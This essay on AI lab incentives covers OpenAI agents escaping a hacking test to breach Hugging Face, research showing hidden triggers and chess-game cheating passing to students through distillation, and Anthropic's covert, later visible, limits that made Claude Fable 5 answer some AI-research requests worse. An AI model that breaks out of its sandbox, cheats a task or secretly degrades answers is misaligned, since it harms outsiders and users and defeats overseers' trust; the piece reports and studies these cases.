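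Those customers also had better protection. OpenAI later found that a model could try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times less often when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. It also concluded that its current monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

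OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some safeguards, because a filter that blocks attacks makes it impossible to measure how well a model can attack. This doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not interfere with the test. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and their main training runs. A company that expected to pay for any damage to strangers would have had a stronger reason to monitor a test in which it asked agents to hack.

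### What OpenAI gave up

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that gives agents isolated computers to work on during training, and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

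OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. For a lab that expects its next model to earn $12 billion a year, as in the earlier example, delaying the launch by two weeks would cost about $460 million. If the lab bore 20% of the damage its models caused, the pause would have to prevent at least $2.3 billion of damage to save the lab that much. Damage to a research cluster is unlikely to justify the pause by itself, so a lab that pauses for two weeks is probably also worried about worse incidents, its reputation or the law. But OpenAI's pause may have set its research back by less than two weeks, because some research continued and staff could use the time for other work.

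On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. It then allowed staff to run Astra only in research environments with stricter security.

OpenAI published figures on what happened to its chips over the following week. The number assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. This made up for about 85% of the decline. The percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the chips:

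| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Work on the most worrying model fell by more than half, but the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the chips they could no longer use on Astra.

The shift is partly good news, because a lab will find it easier to restrict a dangerous model if its chips don't sit idle, and the other models may well be safer. But it also means that restricting one model does little to slow the lab's research as a whole. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and said that debates about the pace of AI should consider where the freed computing power goes.

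These figures cover one week and one kind of training. They also start from a low point, because most Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 was used to test the new safety and security measures.

### Whether OpenAI stopped because it was hurt

OpenAI's timeline gives some support to the idea that damage to its own systems was enough to make it act. The July 19 alert concerned those systems, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs before it had linked them to Hugging Face. In September, it said the July 20 shutdown followed the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI would probably have stopped the agents taking over its cluster even if Hugging Face had never been involved.

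But agents had already harmed OpenAI once that month. They had taken administrator control of an internal service in late June, and on July 4 they overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI had its own interest in repairing the service, and it did so and restarted the tests within three days. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant. One of OpenAI's teams had known since May that the agents could reach strangers, but this had not yet caused the company any obvious trouble.

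The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the damage on July 19 was much worse than the outage. Administrator control of a cluster might have led to a long pause even without an outside victim. OpenAI also learned of the two attacks within about a day of each other, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

Outside pressure meant that OpenAI could hardly have fixed the problem quietly and carried on. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public before OpenAI knew the cause, and Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had already alerted the FBI. In August a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI, and on August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

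Independent investigators might have helped settle the question, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Their review did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which provide strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, but almost all the evidence about why OpenAI stopped comes from the company itself.

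OpenAI most likely stopped the agents because of the harm to itself, and made its response longer and broader because of the harm to another company and the publicity that followed. OpenAI gives this some support by saying that it took the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident.

The Astra restrictions are better evidence of self-discipline, because OpenAI imposed them over what a model might be able to do, before the model had caused any known harm. But OpenAI acted less than three weeks after a public embarrassment, when state officials were already asking questions, so it is hard to know whether a lab would do the same without such pressure.

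### California's lawsuit

Courts can reduce *s* by making a lab pay for harm to others. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that people who rely on computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is a legal version of the argument about externalities.

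Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

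The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, such as pollution, that endanger a whole community. A nuisance claim fits this kind of harm because the victims don't need to have bought anything.

OpenAI agrees that some of the signs should have led to an earlier response, which supports the allegation about missed signs. Whether the harm was foreseeable is more debatable. The agents used previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI couldn't have predicted the exact route. But agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June, which made another escape of some kind quite likely. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were.

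In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This has some support, since Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed escapes during internal tests. But it doesn't help the people harmed, and if every lab has the problem, there is a stronger case for a rule that applies to all of them.

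Bonta is still arguing his case in public. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his November 22 newsletter, where he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The allegations have not been tested in court.

### How much a court can shift

Fines alone might change little, because California's unfair competition law has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could matter far more. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to recover its own costs separately.

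Liability also gives a lab less reason to prevent harm if the lab might not be identified or might win in court. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage to strangers, and there is a 50% chance that anyone identifies the lab and a 50% chance that a court then makes it pay in full. The lab's expected liability is $2.5 million, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $7.5 million. Hugging Face, a technology company, could detect and investigate an intrusion, but a small business might never learn whose agent had been on its server.

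The people affected may have little connection with AI. In November, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of agents trying to hack a university's digital library, getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

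The groups also cite a warning in Anthropic's share sale filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability cannot make a lab bear a loss larger than it can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion, with no insurance, caused $4 trillion of damage, others would bear at least 75% of it, however strict the law was. Both lawsuits seek a court order that changes how a lab tests its models. Such an order doesn't have this limit, because it applies before the damage happens.

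## Why do labs keep large models as teachers?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached outsiders by breaking out of OpenAI's network. A model that stays inside the lab can also affect the public through distillation, in which a lab uses a large model (the teacher) to train a smaller and cheaper one (the student). Customers can judge the student, but if the lab never releases the teacher, only the lab knows what that model is like.

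### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. Averaging the answers of many networks improved predictions, but it was too slow and expensive for a product with millions of users. Hinton and his co-authors trained one small network to imitate the whole group.

Their method uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. Given a photo of a BMW, an image classifier assigns nearly all the probability to "car" and very little to "garbage truck", but still far more to "garbage truck" than to "carrot". The photo's label is only "car", while the teacher's probabilities also contain information about which things look alike.

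Such tiny probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called the temperature, *T*. If *zᵢ* is the network's raw score for answer *i*, its probability for that answer is:

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the teacher's scores are 8 for car, 2 for garbage truck and −4 for carrot. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 4, they are 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, which gives the student much more to learn from.

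The student's training then minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = *a* × *T*² × (−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*) + (1 − *a*) × (−log *c*)

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, and *c* is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The first part is smallest when the student matches the teacher, and the second is smallest when the student is certain of the correct answer. The weight *a* sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the second part much less weight than the first. They included *T*² because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken the first part.

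In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the data they used for distillation. The student guessed "3" too rarely at first, but after they corrected for this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had not trained on any 3s, but it had learned from the teacher's probabilities how much other digits looked like a 3.

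A language model can learn in the same way, by matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But labs now often use a simpler form of distillation, in which the teacher just writes text. The lab collects prompts, such as maths problems, and has the teacher write answers, often with its reasoning. It then filters out bad answers, for example by checking the final result, and trains the student on the rest as though people had written it.

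Distillation can work well for a narrow skill. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a small model that answered in Thai when asked for Lao. After distillation, it reached 93% of the teacher's score on Lao translation and could still use Thai. Together AI sells this kind of training and chose the example, so other skills may transfer less well.

### Author, grader and source of probabilities

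A teacher can also grade training examples it didn't write. Meta used Llama models to judge one set of examples and removed more than half of them as too easy, according to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method that combines grading with the use of probabilities. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token in it. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write it again. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the score is about +0.5. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, and on each token instead of only on the whole answer.

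| Teacher's role | What the student learns from | What the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Text that the teacher wrote | Only the teacher's text |
| Grader | Scores for answers that the student or someone else wrote | The teacher's verdict on each answer |
| Source of probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for the next token | Access to those probabilities, and a student that divides text into tokens in much the same way |

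Rivals can distil a released model without permission because they need only the text it writes. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats this as a safety risk.

### What a teacher saves

The main reason to distil a model is that customers use far more text than a student needs for its training. Suppose a lab serves 10 trillion tokens a month. If the large model costs $50 per million tokens to run, this costs $500 million a month. A student that costs $5 per million does the same job for $50 million. If the student needs 100 billion tokens of the teacher's writing, those cost $5 million, and the lab pays for them only once. (All these figures are illustrative.)

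The lab saves $450 million a month, so it recovers the cost of the training text in eight hours. Even if it throws away four out of five of the teacher's answers, and so spends $25 million generating text, it recovers the cost in less than two days.

A teacher model could plausibly cost ten times as much to run as its student. Meta's largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, uses 288 billion parameters for each token, while its student Maverick uses 17 billion. Behemoth therefore needs roughly 17 times as much calculation per token.

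These sums leave out the cost of training the teacher. If training cost $1 billion and the lab used the teacher for only one student, that student would need to earn at least $1 billion more than a small model trained without a teacher. With five students, each would need to earn $200 million more. A lab that also uses the teacher for its own research can justify the cost more easily, even if no customer pays for the large model.

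Meta reduced the compute needed for distillation by distilling Maverick from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. Behemoth's training run could then supply the probabilities for most of Maverick's data. Meta had to run Behemoth separately only for data it added for Maverick.

### Known teachers and rumoured ones

Behemoth is the best-documented case of a teacher model that customers never got. When Meta announced it on April 5, 2025, the model had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta called it "our most powerful yet" and credited it with substantial improvements in Maverick, which was available to download the same day. Meta trained Maverick on both Behemoth's probabilities and the correct answers, as in Hinton's method, and changed the balance between the two during training.

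Meta had planned to release Behemoth too. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the release had slipped to June and then to "fall or later". Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* cites a July New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. Senior staff were discussing whether to abandon it for a closed model. *Llama 4*, a commentator's notes on the models, concludes that Meta did drop Behemoth. Meta began its next model family in April 2026 with Muse Spark, described in *Introducing Muse Spark*.

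Meta therefore released a student of a model that its own staff reportedly judged too weak to release. So a lab's decision to use a model as a teacher doesn't guarantee that the model would have met the lab's standard for a product. This isn't necessarily alarming, because the complaints were about performance, not safety, and a disappointing two-trillion-parameter model can still contain a lot of knowledge that a small one lacks.

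Google has distilled models from teachers that customers could also use. In May 2024, it announced that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already available to developers. Tang and colleagues cite the 2024 report on Google's open Gemma 2 models as an example of training smaller models on a larger one's probabilities.

A teacher can also be weaker than its student, as when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote alignment training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That was a research project, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic trained the released version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Fable 5 isn't a student of Mythos 5.

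Other claims about secret teachers are rumours. The Decoder reports that Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and some people in the industry suspected that the company had kept it to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in Sonnet's training. A lab may shelve a large model because it is disappointing or too expensive to serve, so the fact that a model wasn't released is poor evidence that the lab is using it to train others.

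### What customers can't judge

Customers put some indirect pressure on the lab to use a good teacher, since they may leave if the student picks up the teacher's faults. But they can complain only about what they notice in the student. They can't see how often the teacher made mistakes, which mistakes the lab filtered out, or what the lab's staff thought of the teacher. Suppose the 100 billion tokens in the example make up 100 million answers, 2% of them faulty. If the filters catch 90% of the faulty answers, 200,000 remain in the training set. The lab's staff may use the teacher every day without reading any of those 200,000 answers.

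Even judging the student can be hard. The Decoder reports that the Llama 4 model that did well on a popular chatbot leaderboard was a version Meta had tuned for that leaderboard, not the one it released. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that ranking was relying on a test of a different model.

Filtering also depends on the fault being visible in the text. A series of experiments shows that this isn't always so.

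### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Their paper appeared in Nature in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design. Researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a student on the numbers and ask it about its favourite animal. The student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" although its training data never mentioned cats.

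The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a Qwen model to love cats and had it generate a million number sequences. After training on those sequences, another copy of the same model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings.

The instruction to love cats seems to also slightly change which numbers the teacher tends to produce. In a copy of the same network, the adjustments that reproduce those number preferences also tend to reproduce the love of cats. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for this, showing that under certain conditions, if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The numbers don't seem to contain a message about cats that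 any reader could decode. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on malicious personas. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, then tested more complicated traits:

- **A skill.** They trained a teacher to count letters, which it did correctly 95.2% of the time. A student that learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%.
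- **A hidden trigger.** They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that saw only the teacher's numbers and its probabilities for them answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the prompt had a man's name or no name.
- **Cheating.** They altered a teacher so that it hacked a chess game it couldn't win fairly. Students that learned from its number sequences and probabilities tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

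The chess experiment is the most worrying for a lab, because it resembles the reward hacking that labs already see in their agents. A filter that searched the training data for cheating would have found only numbers. When the researchers trained students on numbers from teachers without the tendency to cheat, the students hacked the game at most 7.3% of the time, so training on numbers alone wasn't enough to cause the problem.

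These results depend heavily on the method. For the French trigger, the main experiment used 90,000 number sequences with the teacher's probabilities. When the student was trained on only the numbers, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. They also strengthened some effects by training only part of the network, which isn't standard practice.

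### Whether the two models need a common origin

Labs would have less to worry about if traits passed only between copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a love of owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found none between Qwen and OLMo, an open research model, in either direction. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to a model from another family, the student scored 9.5%, almost the same as before. The student didn't lack the ability, since it could learn the skill when they taught it directly.

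Newer results show that a common origin isn't strictly necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama model trained on the Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before. Tang and colleagues studied this more systematically with small models whose training history was public, and found some transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or design.

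With text alone, these effects were usually much smaller. Tang and colleagues looked at the students whose preference for the animal became stronger than any comparison student's. Among their small Pythia models, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in different orders. With the teacher's probabilities, a common origin gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between 26 of the 30 pairs of different models they tried.

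A large teacher and a small student can't have the same starting weights because they differ in size, so a lab that trains the small model only on the large one's text has some protection. It loses much of that protection if it uses the teacher's probabilities, as Meta did with Maverick. A lab is more exposed if it trains a new version of a model on an older version's text and both started from the same base. This case may matter more, since labs often improve a model several times without starting again.

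A model distilled from another lab's model seems less likely to inherit hidden traits if it starts from a different base, at least when the distillation uses only text. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to an American model. By its measure, the teacher was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to China than on comparable questions. The students got better at finance but were no more censored than the original American model. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla work for CTGT, which offers a finance model of this kind, so they had an interest in this result, but it fits independent researchers' experiments.

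Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it is. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect while adjusting all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Nobody has yet shown that subliminal learning has harmed a commercial model, and Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much it matters in practice. A lab's training data is much larger and more varied than a list of numbers, which could dilute a hidden trait. But the data could also strengthen the trait, because it may contain related text as well as the hidden signal.

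### Testing the student

Labs can reply that customers don't need to know the teacher, because a student goes through much more training and testing before release. After distillation, Meta trained Maverick further, including with reinforcement learning, and had people and automated systems attack it to find faults. If the student behaves well after this, its teacher's bad behavior may not matter.

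This reply works well for traits that show up in ordinary use. A tester who asks about favourite animals will quickly discover that a model loves cats. The tendency to hack the chess game was obvious within 64 games. Further training may also remove a bad habit. The experiments on subliminal learning generally tested students straight after distillation, so they don't show how much of a trait would survive a lab's later training.

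The reply is weaker for a fault that appears only with a trigger. The student in the French experiment behaved normally on every prompt without a woman's name. Suppose a similar trigger, unknown to the lab, occurs in one of every 10,000 test prompts. If the student responds to it 23.5% of the time, the lab needs about 128,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once (by the rule of three). A lab that knows the trigger needs about a dozen prompts that contain it. Further training has the same difficulty, because it can't correct behaviour that the training prompts never bring out.

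A lab has to test the student as well as the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the preferences were expressed in the documents that instilled them. But the lab can use what it knows about the teacher to decide what to test in the student. If staff have caught the teacher inventing a user's approval, they can put the student in situations where it needs approval and see what it does. Customers who have never used the teacher wouldn't know to try this unless the lab published the teacher's faults along with the student's.

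## When does a lab gain by withholding its strongest model?

A lab can use a model for its own research, or to train other models, whether or not it also sells access. Withholding means keeping a usable model from general release while still using it internally. This does little to speed up the lab's own work, and its main competitive benefit is that rivals don't get the same help. The lab also gives up a lot of revenue, so withholding makes commercial sense only if the model would help rivals greatly and they have nothing similar.

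| | If the lab withholds the model | If the lab releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' research | Rivals use weaker models or their own | Rivals can buy the model for their engineers |
| Distillation | Rivals have none of its text to train on | Rivals can start collecting its text at once |
| Chips | More are free for research | Some have to serve customers |
| Misuse | Outsiders would have to steal the model first | Safeguards have to stop them |
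| Revenue | None from this model | Sales, including sales to rivals |
| Finding faults | Only staff and invited testers can look | Customers and researchers can look too |
| Reputation | Customers and investors see an older product | They see the lab's best work |

Sales to rivals can be large. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Anthropic earns money from those sales but also helps a competitor.

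### What four months are worth

Suppose a model makes research 1.3 times as fast for anyone who uses it. If the lab withholds it for four months, the lab makes as much progress as it would have made in 5.2 months at the old pace, while its rivals make four months' worth. Its lead grows by 1.2 months. If it releases the model immediately, everyone makes 5.2 months of progress and the lead stays the same. In general:

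lead gained by withholding = (*r₁* − *r₀*) × *t*

Here *r₁* is the rivals' research speed if the lab releases the model, *r₀* is their speed if it doesn't, and *t* is the time in months. The lab's own speed doesn't appear because the lab has the model either way.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2, or about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, withholding it would cost about $570 million a month, or $2.3 billion over four months. The lab would gain only if each of the 1.2 months of lead were worth more than about $1.9 billion, a third of its monthly revenue. A month of lead might be worth that much if large customers sign long contracts with whichever lab is ahead, but it would be worth much less if they switch whenever a better model appears.

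The table shows how the result changes with the rivals' situation. Apart from Anthropic's revenue, all the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Rivals' speed if released | Rivals' speed if withheld | Lead gained in four months | Value of a month's lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have nothing similar | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 months | $1.9 billion |
| Rivals have a model nearly as good | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 months | $5.7 billion |
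| The public version refuses most work on building AI | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 months | $5.7 billion |
| The model doubles research speed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4 months | $570 million |

In the second and third rows, a month of lead would have to be worth as much as everything Anthropic sells in a month for the company to gain by withholding. Withholding looks far better in the last row, which is closer to the future that Stix and colleagues expect. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but the company isn't in that position yet because its main rivals have strong models too.

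Serving customers also takes chips. If that slowed the lab's research by 5%, the lab would lose about 0.26 months of progress over the four months, so withholding would gain it nearly 1.5 months instead of 1.2. But the sales would also pay for chips. At $3 per chip per hour, $570 million would rent about 260,000 chips for a month. Even if half the money went on serving customers, the other half would rent 130,000. Withholding saves chips for a lab that can't get more soon, but a lab that can buy more may get more research done by selling the model.

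Liberty is about whether a private lead grows faster than it leaks away. Suppose a lab gains 1.2 months with each new model, but loses half its total lead before the next one because employees change jobs and rivals copy what they can see. The lead levels off at 2.4 months. If only a tenth leaks each time, the lead approaches 12 months, but the lab needs 24 models to reach 11. A lab that wants a long lead has to keep its secrets very well or gain far more than 1.2 months from each model.

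### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners seems to have made people want it more. *Release tension* (2026), an article in The Economist, reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list of partners, and that within days the board of an Asian lender had summoned its chief executive to explain how it could get access too. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for the next two months, and by early June it had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The restricted release cost Anthropic sales, but it advertised the model very well, at least while customers could hope to join later.

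The delay also gave Anthropic's researchers a head start. If the model made research 1.3 times as fast and rivals had nothing like it, Anthropic would have gained four and a half weeks of research progress in the 15 weeks between wide internal use and the first general release of a Mythos-class model.

Anthropic didn't necessarily restrict the model to get ahead. It shared the model with Google, which a company trying to hold back its rivals might not have done. But this is weak evidence, because Google had access only for defensive security work, which would have done little to help it train its own models.

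Anthropic also found that releasing such a model takes substantial resources. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams in the month before the launch. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that took the model offline, because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and found that much weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

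Amazon's discovery led Anthropic to improve its product by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. A lab that withholds its model avoids the expense of a launch but loses testers like Amazon.

### Fable 5's limits on AI development

A lab can also release a model and withhold only the help that would be most useful to its rivals. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with limits on requests to help build frontier models.

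In the version Anthropic first announced, users wouldn't have known when the limits applied. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which contrasted these limits with the visible ones on biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well than it could. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. An engineer who asked for help with a training system might have used a deliberately weakened answer, or blamed the model for it.

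Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers were furious, and the company backed down within a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes its apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, two days after the launch, and the limits are now visible to users.

In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explains that it kept the safeguard secret because a hidden one is harder to probe, so the company can target it more narrowly. Users who can see when they have triggered a limit can reword the request until it gets through, so the visible version has to catch more harmless requests.

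But a hidden limit casts doubt on far more than 0.03% of answers, because nobody could have told whether a poor answer about machine learning was an honest mistake or a deliberate one. The market argument depends on buyers who can notice faults. Here outside pressure worked very quickly, and much as that argument predicts. However, the critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and they got the limits made visible but not removed.

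Anthropic defends the limits partly on the grounds that other developers may have weaker safeguards, although it says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. In its statement to WIRED, it put more weight on foreign adversaries, who might use Claude to optimise their chips and erode the advantage of the US and its allies.

Many critics thought Anthropic was protecting its lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the hidden limits gave new support to people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Understanding AI inferred in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially Chinese ones. Anthropic's system card calls the original limits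 "competitive use safeguards".

Both motives would lead to much the same classifier, so its existence can't settle the argument. A better test would be whether Anthropic offered full access to a rival with safeguards as good as its own. The classifiers Anthropic described sort requests by topic, so they hinder both careful and reckless competitors. Howard's objection is also strong. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own research adds to the danger, and every lab can claim that its safeguards make it the exception. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* expresses unease about a private company making such choices, but notes that forcing it to sell to competitors would also have drawbacks.

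The limits may not protect Anthropic's lead much. Anthropic says they shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research, so rivals can still use Fable 5 for most of their code and experiments. The third row of the table, in which the limits remove two thirds of the benefit to rivals, probably overstates their effect.

### Astra and the model after it

In August 2026, OpenAI also slowed Astra's release because it was concerned that the model might have reached the "Critical" level, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. On September 1, the company confirmed that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI would soon release the model broadly but at first keep its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

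Four days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, wrote on X that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the post, which Liberty reproduces, he added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward six months, from mid-2027 to its next developer conference.

Sottiaux had a new product to promote, and "some of our plans" may mean the few that benefited most. Saving six months on those plans isn't the same as having a six-month lead in AI research. But Sottiaux was unusually frank in the post about the benefit of having a model to oneself. A carmaker earns nothing from a car it delays for safety reasons, whereas OpenAI's staff could still use Astra to build other products while it was delayed.

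A lab that keeps using its model internally loses less from a safety delay than it appears to from outside. This doesn't show that OpenAI delayed Astra for competitive reasons, and the company also restricted Astra's internal use, which is good evidence that it didn't.

On September 8, three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable" than Astra, so OpenAI already had a stronger model by the time customers could use Astra.

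A lab in this position gives up less by releasing its older model than its new one. Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the older one, which the lab sells, makes it 1.3 times as fast. Rivals speed up, but the lab still gains 0.2 months of lead every month and earns revenue from the sales. Selling only the older model may therefore be more profitable than withholding both.

Sometimes a lab withholds a model because it isn't worth launching. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it seemed more powerful than Mythos, yet Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. Model 2 was a smaller step forward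 than Mythos had been, and Fable 5.1 came out only 18 days after the disclosure, so Anthropic had little reason to pay for an extra launch. Still, the staff who used Model 2 every day had a better tool than any customer could buy.

### Distillation by rivals

Releasing a model also lets rivals train their own models on its output. On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models for this purpose since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers that hid who was using the models, switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

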